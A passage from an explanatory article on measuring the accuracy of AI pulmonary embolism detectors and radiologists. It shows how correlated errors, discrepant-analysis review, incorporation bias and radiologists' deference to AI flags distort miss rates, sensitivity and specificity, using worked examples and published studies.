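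When errors are correlated, the radiologist accepts more flags, both true and false. This adds p·cD + (1−p)·cH to the numerator of the fraction in the first formula, the same amount as when evaluators score the AI against reports. In the shared-errors example, the apparent miss rate drops to 12.0%.

| Radiologist scored against AI flags | True value | Independent-errors example | Shared-errors example |
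|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 24.8% | 12.0% |
| Specificity | 99% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Flags the radiologist rejected | | 2,682 | 1,300 |
| Real clots among them | | 900 | 200 |
| Missed clots that the AI did not flag | | 100 | 800 |

A perfect radiologist would reject all 1,800 false flags and so appear to miss 16.7% of clots. The radiologist in the shared-errors example misses 1,000 clots but has a lower apparent miss rate, 12.0%. The AI's errors also distort the radiologist's apparent specificity. In the independent-errors example, half of the radiologist's apparent false alarms are real clots that the AI missed.

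Comparing the AI's false flags with the radiologists' misses gives a rough idea of how many of the flags radiologists reject are real misses. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the AI raised 36 false flags, while radiologists reading alone missed 17 clots and raised 12 false alarms. The radiologists must have rejected at least 24 of the AI's false flags. Even if the AI had flagged all 17 missed clots, most of the rejected flags would have been false.

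The distortion is much larger when the disease is rare. Suppose only 1% of patients have a clot, and the two readers are as accurate as before and make independent errors. Among 100,000 scans, the AI then flags 900 patients with clots and 1,980 healthy patients. The radiologist rejects about 2,050 of these 2,880 flags and so appears to miss 71% of the clots, although only 90 of the rejected flags are real clots.

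This is realistic for scans that doctors order for other reasons. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a review that covers AI for blood clots in cancer patients, only about 35% of flags for unexpected embolism are correct. If those flags were treated as the truth, a radiologist who made no mistakes would appear to miss 65% of clots. A very specific detector can avoid the problem. In the Dublin study, radiologists had reported a clot on 21 of the 27 flagged scans, even though fewer than 1% of all scans had one, because the AI flagged only about one in 700 of the others.

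### Missed clots and moving thresholds

The 12.0% in the shared-errors example is close to the true 10% only by chance. Of the 1,300 rejected flags, 1,100 are false and 200 mark clots the radiologist missed. The radiologist's other 800 misses are not counted because the AI missed those clots too. Experts who reviewed the rejected flags could remove the 1,100 false ones but would not find the 800 clots that both missed.

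The same limitation affects the British audit. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that their radiologists had missed far fewer findings than the 3 to 5% they had expected from earlier estimates. For clots, the confirmed misses came to 0.28% of scans. But the image program was set to 60% sensitivity for clots, so it would leave about four in ten unflagged. The audit could not count clots that both the program and the radiologists missed. The 0.28% is also a share of all scans, most of them from patients without a clot, so it is not the proportion of clots missed.

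A radiologist's score also depends on how the AI's developer has set the threshold. A detector usually calculates a score for each scan and flags those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more clots and raises more false alarms. With the radiologist from the independent-errors example and invented but plausible settings for the AI, the results are:

| AI setting | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Flags | Radiologist's apparent miss rate |
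|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cutoff | 80% | 99.5% | 8,450 | 14.7% |
| Original cutoff | 90% | 98% | 10,800 | 24.8% |
| Low cutoff | 95% | 95% | 14,000 | 38.6% |

The radiologist's true miss rate is 10% in every row. A software update that changed the cutoff could make a department appear to improve or decline overnight.

### What 389 radiologists did with the flags

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, give the most detailed account of how radiologists and an AI embolism detector disagree in ordinary practice. They collected 117,063 CT angiograms that 389 radiologists had read at eight sites of an American health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. They studied how radiologists respond to the AI and did not treat its flags as the truth, but their data show what would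 happen if someone did.

After the AI was introduced, 53,880 scans, about 86% of the scans in that period, had both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis.

| | Radiologist positive | Radiologist negative |
|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| **AI negative** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The radiologists missed 16.3% of embolisms if the AI's flags are the reference standard, and the AI missed 15.0% if the radiologists' reports are. The same four numbers in the table support either conclusion and give no basis for choosing between them.

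The radiologists rejected about 940 flags, and their true miss rate depends on how many of those were real clots. Evidence from another health system suggests that most were not. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that experts at Northwell Health in New York sided with the radiologist on 85.6% of rejected flags. If the same share applied here, and the flags that radiologists accepted were all correct, the radiologists would have missed just under 3% of the clots that the AI flagged. That figure does not include clots that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

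Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues emphasize that the average radiologist agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its flags, which they interpret as greater readiness to accept a negative result. That may be right, but the gap would exist even if the radiologists had never seen the AI's output, because most patients don't have a clot and two reasonably accurate readers will nearly always agree on negatives. In the independent-errors example, where the two readers work separately, the radiologist agrees with 98% of the AI's negative results and 75% of its flags. In the shared-errors example, the figures are 99.6% and 88%.

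Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. The share of AI-negative scans on which they diagnosed a clot stayed at 2 to 3% throughout. An evaluator who took the flags as the truth would conclude that the radiologists had cut their miss rate by more than half.

If radiologists had become better at finding clots, they should also have started diagnosing more embolisms, unless something else offset the increase. But they diagnosed embolisms on 10.1% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.3% afterward. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned when to trust the flags, begun to defer to them, or felt pressure to avoid liability for a missed clot. The mix of hospitals also changed, since three sites supplied nearly all of the first year's data and the others joined later.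 None of these explanations requires radiologists to have become better at finding clots.

Williams, Gandomi and colleagues found a similar decline in a study of 29,492 scans at Northwell (*Sociodemographic disparities in diagnostic discordance between radiologists and a commercial AI algorithm*). The odds that the AI and the radiologist disagreed fell by about 8% per quarter.

### Ranking radiologists by agreement

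Under fairly strict conditions, the flags can still show which radiologists miss more clots than others, even if every apparent miss rate is too high. Suppose two radiologists read the same mix of patients, have the same specificity, and make errors that are independent of the AI's. If one truly misses 10% of clots and the other 20%, their apparent miss rates in the imaginary hospital are 24.8% and 33.2%. The order is correct, and the gap is only slightly too small.

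Patients are seldom so evenly distributed. At the eight sites that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the share of scans with a diagnosed embolism ranged from 6.9% to 11.3%. If those were the true prevalences, the same radiologist and AI, with the accuracies from the independent-errors example, would have an apparent miss rate of 30.5% at the site with the lowest prevalence and 23.2% at the site with the highest. In Dublin, unexpected clots were about five times as common among inpatients as among outpatients, so a radiologist assigned to the outpatient clinic would have a much higher apparent miss rate than an equally accurate colleague reading inpatient scans.

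Patients' age and race matter as well as prevalence. Williams and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement between the AI and the radiologist were 65% higher for patients over 65 and 25% higher for Black patients, after adjusting for clinical setting and other characteristics. They attribute the pattern to the AI's performance, although disagreement alone can't show which was wrong. Either way, a radiologist with many older patients will probably reject more flags.

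Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how AI affects diagnostic skill. Random assignment would make the patients comparable, but the ranking would still reward radiologists who diagnose clots freely. Someone who reported an embolism on every scan would never reject a flag and would have an apparent miss rate of zero.

Less extreme cases can also make the worse radiologist look better. The usual radiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A colleague with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90% misses more clots and raises ten times as many false alarms. But the colleague also agrees with more of the AI's false flags, so the colleague's apparent miss rate is 24.2%, slightly lower than the usual radiologist's 24.8%.

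Something like this may explain one of the differences in the American data. Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags on average, and male radiologists 18.0%. The women also diagnosed an embolism on 4.0% of the scans that the AI had called negative, compared with 2.2% for the men. This second difference could easily be due to chance, but together the figures fit the explanation that women were more willing to diagnose clots at least as well as the explanation that they missed fewer.

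The AI's errors must also be unrelated to who reads the scan. In the two invented examples, the radiologist is equally accurate but appears to miss twice as many clots when their errors are independent of the AI's. Some detectors process mainly horizontal slices, so a radiologist who mainly reads those slices might share more of the AI's mistakes than one who checks every plane, and would rank higher as a result.

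Inspecting the AI's evidence may also lower a radiologist's rank. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist moved the pointer over an alert to inspect it. The radiologists who inspected alerts least often and those who inspected them most often both rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between rejected only 9%. They suggest that the least engaged group was bypassing the alerts and that the most engaged group was finding reasons to reject false ones. If so, a ranking based on flags would rank the most careful readers the same as those who ignored the AI.

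Finally, many radiologists see too few flags for a meaningful score. The 44 who read the fewest scans in the AI period read 300 in total, which would produce about 30 flags at the average rate. Even ten flags per radiologist would be too few. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about one in six would reject none of their ten and one in sixteen would reject at least four. Some of the spread that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found, from radiologists who rejected almost none of their flags to those who rejected half, is therefore likely to be noise.

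### Second scans after a rejected flag

A later scan may not settle whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for second CT angiograms within 30 days among 35,896 patients who had a first scan with AI, and found them for only 1,375 (3.8%). Among those whose first flag the radiologist had rejected, the AI and the radiologist agreed that the second scan was negative in 65.4% of cases and positive in 30.8%.

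The percentages and reported test statistics correspond to just 26 patients, 17 of them negative on the second scan and 8 positive. That is too few to conclude that the radiologist had been right about two thirds of the time and the AI about one third. A 95% confidence interval for the 30.8% who were positive runs from about 17% to 50%.

These 26 were also a small, unusual minority of the 500 to 600 patients with a rejected flag. As with the repeat scans described earlier, doctors chose whom to scan again, and some clots may have formed after the first scan. Patients who recovered had little reason to return, whether or not they had had a clot, and a new clot in a patient who got worse would make a false flag look correct.

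A negative second scan is also inconclusive, because a clot present on the first scan may have dissolved. Blood thinners help the body clear clots, and a doctor may prescribe them even if the first scan was reported as negative, for example to treat a clot in the leg. Some clots also disappear without treatment. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite a study in which most of the unexpected clots that had gone unreported shrank or vanished untreated, although almost a quarter of the patients had a clot that grew or developed a new one.

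When both readers had called a patient's first scan positive, they both called the second scan positive only 36.1% of the time. This doesn't mean that most of the original diagnoses were wrong, since most of these patients had probably received treatment. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot at first, both readers called 54.2% of second scans negative, which could likewise reflect either mistaken diagnoses or successful treatment.

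The second scan is also a CT angiogram, read by a radiologist and the same AI with much the same weaknesses as before. If the radiologist missed a small clot near the edge of the lung on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI may both miss it on the second, and the patient will then be among the 17 whose flags seem to have been false.

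## Reviewing only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagree

Few patients have a second scan, but experts can re-read the first. Re-reading a whole archive would cost too much, so evaluators often have experts review only the discordant scans, where the AI's output differs from the radiologist's report. Wherever the two agree, the evaluators accept the answer as correct. One or more experts adjudicate the rest, assigning each disputed scan a final label. The evaluators then combine the accepted and adjudicated labels into a new reference standard and use it to recalculate the accuracy of both the AI and the radiologist.

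Reviewing only the disagreements saves a lot of work. In the imaginary hospital, experts would read 4,464 of the 100,000 scans in the independent-errors example and 1,700 in the shared-errors example. The design also seems fair, since the experts decide the disputed scans rather than the AI or the radiologist.

In a two-sided review, the experts see every disputed scan, whether the AI or the radiologist called it positive. In a one-sided review, they see only the scans that the AI flagged and the radiologist reported as negative. The British audit described above was one-sided, so it could identify clots that radiologists had missed, but not clots they had reported that weren't there.

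### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Microbiologists call this method discrepant analysis, and in the 1990s they used it widely to evaluate new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The established test was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. Culture gives very few false positives but misses many infections. The new tests copied fragments of the bacterium's genetic material until there was enough to detect, so they could find infections that culture missed. With culture as the reference standard, each of these extra infections counted as a false positive. Laboratories therefore carried out a one-sided review, in which they ran a further test only on samples that were positive on the new test and negative on culture, and reclassified the patient as infected if the further test was also positive.

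Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the method favors the new test. This is a form of incorporation bias, because the new test's own result determines which samples are retested. Retesting can only improve the new test's apparent accuracy. It may turn an apparent false positive into a true positive, but nobody retests the samples on which the new test and culture agree, even though both may be wrong.

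Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, defended the method more narrowly by comparing its bias with that of using culture alone, under conditions typical of a chlamydia study. They found that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than with culture alone. For sensitivity, the comparison depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

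A hypothetical example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are infected and culture finds 70% of the infections. The new test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, its errors are independent of culture's, and the further test is perfect.

| New test's measured accuracy | True value | Culture alone | Culture plus retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
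| Sensitivity, if culture's specificity is 100% | 90% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity, if culture's specificity is 99% | 90% | 79.9% | 85.0% |

If culture never gives a false positive, the new test's sensitivity among culture-positive patients is already correct. Retesting then adds the 270 infections that only the new test found and leaves out the 30 that both tests missed, so the estimate becomes too high. But if culture gives a false positive in 1% of uninfected patients, the new test's correct negatives in those patients are counted as missed infections. Its measured sensitivity starts 10 points too low, and retesting halves the error.

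*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) showed that neither side of the argument was right in general. Discrepant analysis always gives higher figures than the original comparison, but either set of figures may be closer to the truth. Evaluators who retest only the disputed samples can't tell which is closer. Hawkins and colleagues recommended also retesting some of the samples on which the tests agreed, an approach discussed in a later section.

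The critics have had more influence. Lipman and Astles concluded in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the method usually makes a test look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity, according to *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016). *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also lists it as a source of bias and recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" when a study compares a test with an imperfect one. But Subtil and colleagues derived formulas for two-sided review with both independent and correlated errors, and found that two-sided review was the best of the methods they compared under some conditions.

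### What a perfect adjudicator can correct

For imaging AI, the radiologist's report serves as the reference standard in place of culture. In both examples, the radiologist in the imaginary hospital makes 1,900 errors, missing 1,000 clots and raising 900 false alarms. The review can correct an error only if the AI disagreed with the radiologist on that scan.

| Radiologist's error | AI's output | Independent-errors example | Shared-errors example | Reviews that correct it |
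|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clot | Positive | 900 | 200 | One-sided and two-sided |
| False alarm | Negative | 882 | 200 | Two-sided |
| Missed clot | Negative | 100 | 800 | Neither |
| False alarm | Positive | 18 | 700 | Neither |

A perfect adjudicator in a two-sided review corrects 1,782 of the 1,900 errors in the independent-errors example but only 400 in the shared-errors example. The adjudicator never sees the remaining errors because the radiologist and the AI agree on those scans.

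Let m be the shared misses and f the shared false alarms, each as a proportion of all scans. The new reference standard counts the shared misses as healthy and the shared false alarms as diseased, so

measured sensitivity = (p·SeA + f) / (p − m + f)

measured specificity = [(1−p)·SpA + m] / (1 − p − f + m).

Neither figure can be lower than its true value. For sensitivity, shared misses make the denominator smaller, and shared false alarms add the same number to the numerator and denominator, which also raises a fraction below one. The AI's true sensitivity is 90% in both examples, but its measured sensitivity is 9,018 / 9,918, or 90.9%, in the independent-errors example and 9,700 / 9,900, or 98.0%, in the shared-errors example.

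| AI scored against | Sensitivity, independent errors | Sensitivity, shared errors | Specificity, independent errors | Specificity, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnoses | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Reports without review | 82.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| One-sided review | 83.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Two-sided review | 90.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Two-sided review nearly removes the error in sensitivity when the readers' errors are independent. When the errors are shared, it increases the overestimate from 6 points to 8. Almost all of that 8-point error comes from the 800 shared misses. The measured sensitivity would be 90.7% if the experts found those clots but left the 700 shared false alarms in place, and 97.8% if they removed the false alarms but left the misses.

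Which side of the chlamydia dispute is right depends on how many errors the AI shares with the radiologists' reports. At a hospital about a third of the way from the independent-errors example to the shared-errors example, with 335 shared misses and 247 shared false alarms, the AI's measured sensitivity would be 86.7% against the reports and 93.3% after two-sided review. Both estimates are 3.3 points from the true value of 90%. With fewer shared errors, the review brings the estimate closer to the truth and Green, Black and Johnson's defense holds, while with more, the review moves it further away and Hadgu's objection holds. Once the overlap is large enough for the reports alone to overstate the AI's sensitivity, even a review by a perfect adjudicator can only make the estimate worse.

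The overlap also matters in screening programs that use two tests in a row. Using a model of a trial with tests similar to mammography and breast MRI, *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* identifies three factors that determine the bias: the chance that both tests miss the same cancer, the prevalence, and the share of participants who have a further procedure.

One-sided review barely improves the AI's measured sensitivity, even when errors are independent. The 882 false alarms that only the radiologist raised stay in the reference standard as clots, so they count as misses by the AI. The radiologist's measured specificity is 100% regardless of how many false alarms there were, because nobody checks positive reports.

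Two-sided review removes one serious defect of using reports as the truth. A perfect detector would score 100% on both measures instead of 90.9% and 98.9%, and the radiologist's accuracy would be measured correctly. But if the software copied the reports, the experts would have nothing to review, and both the software and the radiologist would still score 100%.

A comparison between the two readers is more reliable than either reader's own score. Shared misses and shared false alarms affect both readers equally, so with a perfect adjudicator, the reader with the higher true sensitivity also has the higher measured sensitivity. In the two examples, the AI and the radiologist are equally sensitive, and their measured sensitivities are also equal, although in one example both are measured at 98.0% instead of the true 90%.

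Real adjudicators make mistakes, but random mistakes have little effect on the AI's measured sensitivity here. If the adjudicator mislabeled 10% of the disputed scans, that sensitivity would be 91.0% in the independent-errors example and still 98.0% in the shared-errors example. Mistakes that consistently favor either the radiologist or the AI are more serious, and a particular risk when the adjudicators know the AI's result.

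Some evaluators avoid the main problem by having experts also read the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agree. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, two more senior radiologists independently read every scan after the initial report. All three then discussed any disagreement, including disagreements with the AI. This design gives experts two more chances to find a clot that the first radiologist and the AI both missed, but it requires two extra readings per scan.

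### 32,501 scans at Northwell Health

The previous section's figure on rejected flags comes from a two-sided review by Shlomit Goldberg-Stein and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York. They compared a detector made by Aidoc with radiologists' diagnoses on 32,501 CT angiograms from about 18 months of routine use. The detector's results matched the radiologists' diagnoses on 97.8% of the scans, Iversen reports. Chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and agreed with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

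The study's percentages and totals correspond to the following table.

| | Radiologist positive | Radiologist negative |
|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 2,717, all accepted as clots | 181, of which experts confirmed 26 as clots |
| **AI negative** | 538, of which experts confirmed 483 as clots | 29,065, all accepted as free of clots |

According to RT Medical's summary, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on 2,717 scans, only the radiologist found one on 483, and only the AI found one on 26. That makes 3,226 scans with a clot. The AI's sensitivity was therefore 2,743 / 3,226, or 85.0%.

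Goldberg-Stein said in a statement that radiologists who had the AI's results achieved a sensitivity of 99.2%, which is (3,226 − 26) / 3,226. The only misses included are the 26 clots that the AI flagged and the radiologist rejected. Any clot that both missed is in one of the 29,065 scans that the study accepted as clot-free, so it is left out of both the misses and the total number of clots.

Even a small number of such clots would change the result. In the independent-errors example, 0.11% of double-negative scans contain a clot, and in the shared-errors example 0.90% do. Those examples suit this comparison fairly well, since about 10% of the Northwell scans had a clot. At the lower rate, the 29,065 scans would contain 33 missed clots, the radiologists' sensitivity would be 98.2%, and the AI's would be 84.2%, down from 85.0%. At the higher rate, the scans would contain 262 missed clots,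 and sensitivity would be 91.7% for the radiologists and 78.6% for the AI.

Diagnostic Imaging reports a lower figure from another study, in which radiologists' sensitivity was 93.9% with an AI triage system and 87.7% without it. Different patients, software and reference standards could explain some or all of the gap between the two studies, so the gap isn't an estimate of Northwell's shared misses. But the lower figure suggests that 99.2% is closer to an upper limit than a typical value.

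The count of 26 clots was also about 93 in an earlier version of the results. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) covered a conference presentation of the same 32,501 scans, in which the AI was right in 23% of disagreements, compared with 11% in the final version. The numbers in the presentation imply that radiologists had rejected 246 flags, compared with 181 in the final version. The AI's total number of flags was 2,898 in both, so the change must have been in how the researchers recorded the radiologists' diagnoses.

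Most likely, about 65 reports had described a clot but the researchers had first recorded them as negative. They had extracted the diagnoses from fields in the report templates and cross-checked them with a text-analysis program. An adjudicator who looks only at the image can't catch such an error, because the clot is there and the adjudicator confirms it as one that the radiologist missed. Correcting the records raised the radiologists' measured sensitivity from 97.0% to 99.2% and eliminated more than two thirds of their apparent misses.

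### A study in which the AI did better

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, the 2023 study of 3,316 patients described earlier, used the same design with software from the same company but reached the opposite ranking. The AI and the radiologist agreed on 633 positive and 2,588 negative scans, and experts reviewed the other 95. The AI's sensitivity was 96.8%, compared with 91.6% for the original reports, and its specificity was 99.9%, compared with 99.7%.

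Part of the contrast comes from whether radiologists had the AI's results when they reported the scans. In the 2023 study they had no embolism software, so every clot that the AI found and the radiologist overlooked remained a disagreement. At Northwell they had the AI's results, so if a flag led a radiologist to notice a clot, the scan became an agreement and the AI's contribution was not counted separately.

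That can't explain why the AI's sensitivity was 85.0% in one study and 96.8% in the other. The patients, scanners and software versions may have differed. Clots were twice as common in the 2023 study, at 21.6% of patients, perhaps because its doctors ordered the scan more selectively and saw more obvious disease. The two studies' adjudicators may also have applied different standards to small clots.

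Small clots account for most of the AI's lead in the 2023 study. Of the 60 clots that the radiologists missed, 46 were in subsegmental arteries, as were 16 of the 23 that the AI missed. Experts disagree most often about clots in these arteries, so a different panel might have rejected many of them. If half of the subsegmental clots missed by each were not real, the AI's sensitivity would be 97.8% and the radiologists' 94.6%, and the gap would shrink from 5.2 percentage points to 3.2.

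The researchers acknowledged that they had not reviewed the scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed, but argued that errors made by both would not have affected the comparison. They were right about the ranking, but shared misses would lower both sensitivities. If 0.90% of the double-negative scans contained a clot, there would be 23 shared misses, and the sensitivities would be 93.8% for the AI and 88.8% for the reports.

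When a disease is rare, even a few cases that both the radiologists and the AI miss can noticeably inflate their measured sensitivity. Imaging Technology News (2022) describes a similar comparison on chest CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. After adjudication there were 40 unexpected embolisms, seven found only by the radiologists and four only by the AI. The original reports therefore had a sensitivity of 90% and the AI 82.5%. If there were four more embolisms that both had missed, the figures would be 82% and 75%.

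### Audits for missed findings

Hospitals also use one-sided review to look for findings that their radiologists missed, without trying to measure the AI's accuracy. Wildman-Tobriner, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Missed Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, audited 11,913 body CT scans from one year at one center, all ordered for reasons other than a suspected lung clot. One program analyzed the images and another analyzed the reports, and people then reviewed the results in two steps. They confirmed 49 clots that the original radiologists had missed, in addition to the 79 identified in the original reports.

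Such an audit can identify patients who had a clot that nobody reported, so that the hospital can act on it. In the British audit, Bhatia and colleagues removed patients' names from the scans but kept a coded link so that the hospital could notify a patient's doctors of a significant missed finding. Radiologists can also study the confirmed cases to learn what they tend to overlook. Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues counted how many missed clots were subsegmental, how many patients had more than one, and how many showed strain on the right side of the heart.

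"Confirmed" still means that experts agreed on what they saw in the image. In this audit, the reviewers' kappa was 0.76 for scans that included the chest and 0.86 for scans of only the abdomen and pelvis, which show just the lowest part of the lungs. Agreement was much better than in the small study of cancer patients described in the first section, but a few of the 49 may not have been real clots.

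It is tempting to turn the counts into a miss rate. Dividing 49 by the 128 known clots gives 38%, and *The Algorithmic Lung Detective*, an editorial on AI for pulmonary embolism, cites the same percentage for embolisms that radiologists missed and AI later detected. If all 128 clots were real, 38% is the lowest possible miss rate for these scans. The true rate depends on how many of the radiologists' misses the AI also missed:

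| Share of the radiologists' misses that the AI flags | Clots missed by both | Radiologists' true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 41% |
| 60% | 33 | 51% |
| 20% | 196 | 76% |

The top and bottom rows use the rates from the two invented examples, in which the AI flags 900 or 200 of the radiologist's 1,000 missed clots. The middle row uses the sensitivity setting of the clot detector in the British audit. An audit's own data can't show which row is closest, because nobody reads the double-negative scans. The AI's published sensitivity doesn't settle the question either, because it is an average over all clots, including the obvious ones, while the audit depends on how well the AI finds the clots that radiologists overlook.

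The count of confirmed misses is also a poor way to track improvement if the hospital gives its radiologists the same AI. Suppose they learn to accept every correct flag and reject every false one. The next audit would find no missed clots, but they would still miss 800 in the shared-errors example.

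## When the AI's output influences the reference standard

The calculations so far have assumed that the radiologist and the AI read the scans separately and that adjudicators judge only the images. But in a hospital that already uses the AI, the people who decide the reference diagnosis may see its output, and some evaluators count that output toward the diagnosis. Both practices bring the reference closer to the AI's answers, so the AI usually looks more accurate than it is. This is called incorporation bias, and the statistician Nancy Obuchowski notes in *Recognizing and Controlling Bias* (2022) that it often favors the new technology.

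### Giving the AI a vote

Suppose that two radiologists and the AI decide each diagnosis in the imaginary hospital by majority vote, and that all three make errors independently. Whenever the radiologists disagree, the AI's answer decides the diagnosis and therefore counts as correct. The AI's measured sensitivity is 91.6%, while its true sensitivity is 90%. Against a panel of three equally skilled radiologists, its measured sensitivity would be 89.8%.

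The effect is small because the radiologists agree on most scans. It is easier to see with a worthless test, such as a coin toss, which has a sensitivity of 50%. A panel of three radiologists would measure that sensitivity correctly, but if the coin replaced one of the radiologists, its measured sensitivity would be 59%.

Ndiaye and colleagues compared a commercial AI program with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays from 50 dogs and cats. For each possible finding, the reference standard was the median opinion of the AI and the radiologists who had read the case, fewer than six on average. Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that the program was almost as good as the best radiologist. In a commentary on the study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticized this reasoning as circular and pointed out that nobody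 had checked the consensus against surgery, tissue or the animals' later health.

Including the AI's vote in the reference standard probably did not raise its overall score by much, since one vote among six or so matters only when the others are almost evenly split. Each radiologist was also scored against a standard that included their own reading, so the radiologists benefited too. Evaluators can avoid the problem by scoring each reader, human or AI, against the consensus of the others.

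Joslyn and colleagues describe other weaknesses that may matter more. The consensus was "normal" for 84% of findings, so a program that labeled every finding normal would have been 84% accurate. Even with its own vote counted in the consensus, the AI detected only 69% of the abnormal findings.

The AI's answers also affected which findings the study treated as difficult. Ndiaye and colleagues sorted findings into low and high ambiguity by how much the readers disagreed, and the AI was one of the readers. If every radiologist correctly called a finding normal and the AI called it abnormal, the AI's mistake made an easy finding look more ambiguous, so the AI's results on "difficult" findings are hard to interpret. Joslyn and colleagues would prefer a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the readers being tested, such as confirmed diagnoses that radiologists often miss.

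### Reports written after the radiologist has seen the flags

Once a hospital has installed an AI detector, radiologists may see its flags before they finish their reports. If evaluators later use those reports as the reference standard, they are comparing the AI with diagnoses it may have influenced.

To isolate the effect, suppose the radiologist in the imaginary hospital would diagnose every patient correctly without the AI. The AI flags 9,000 of the 10,000 patients with a clot and 1,800 of the 90,000 without one. The radiologist now sees the flags and accepts some of the false ones, reporting clots that aren't there.

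| Share of false flags the radiologist adopts | AI's measured specificity | AI's measured positive predictive value | Radiologist's true specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 86.7% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

The AI is the same in every row. Its measured specificity rises because evaluators count each false flag that the radiologist adopts as a true positive, so the AI appears to improve as the radiologist's diagnoses get worse.

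Deference to negative results has a larger effect on sensitivity, because far fewer patients have a clot. If the lack of a flag led the same radiologist to overlook half of the 1,000 clots that the AI missed, the AI's measured sensitivity would rise from 90% to 94.7%.

### Why later agreement is weak evidence

Radiologists may also agree with an AI more often because it has helped them. Two hypothetical hospitals both start from the independent-errors example. In Hospital A, the flags alert radiologists to all 900 clots that the AI found and they would have missed. In Hospital B, radiologists find no additional clots but accept half of the 1,782 false flags they would otherwise have rejected.

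| | Before the AI | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' true sensitivity | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Radiologists' true specificity | 99% | 99% | 98.0% |
| AI's measured sensitivity | 82.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| AI's measured specificity | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Scans on which the AI and the report agree | 95.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Patients are much better off in Hospital A and worse off in Hospital B, but evaluators who compare the AI with the reports get the same results in both. The same ambiguity affects the American data described earlier, in which the share of flags that radiologists rejected fell from about 30% to about 12%.

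High agreement isn't impressive by itself, since the two readers agree on 95.5% of scans before any radiologist has seen a flag.

### An experiment with false flags

Radiologists sometimes follow an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested this with brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI detector and once without. On ten of the scans, the detector marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

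The three least experienced readers, all trainees, rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For three board-certified radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. For three experienced neuroradiologists, it was 19 both with and without the AI.

Not all of these changes would have turned a negative report into a positive one, because the scale had four steps and some readers may have moved only from "certainly not present" to "likely not present". But the trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings when they saw the AI's marks and for 9 when they did not. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up on a flag they doubted, for fear of legal consequences. In a hospital report, that caution would probably appear as "aneurysm cannot be excluded",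 which some evaluators would count as a positive diagnosis.

The experiment may have encouraged more deference to the AI than usual, because Kim and colleagues showed the readers five correct examples to build trust and told them to look at the AI's marks first. Three readers per group is also too few for a precise estimate. Still, the pattern suggests that an evaluation based on trainees' reports is more vulnerable to this bias than one based on specialists' reports.

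The AI also helped the trainees, who found all the aneurysms with it and 69% without it. Their readings therefore showed both the benefit in Hospital A and the deference in Hospital B. Many readers assumed the developer had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. If radiologists in ordinary practice think the same way, they may search unflagged scans less carefully.

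### Adjudicators who see the AI's marks

Expert adjudicators can be influenced in the same way. As the previous section showed, random mistakes by adjudicators have little effect on the AI's measured sensitivity. Mistakes that favor the AI have a larger effect, mainly on the radiologist's score.

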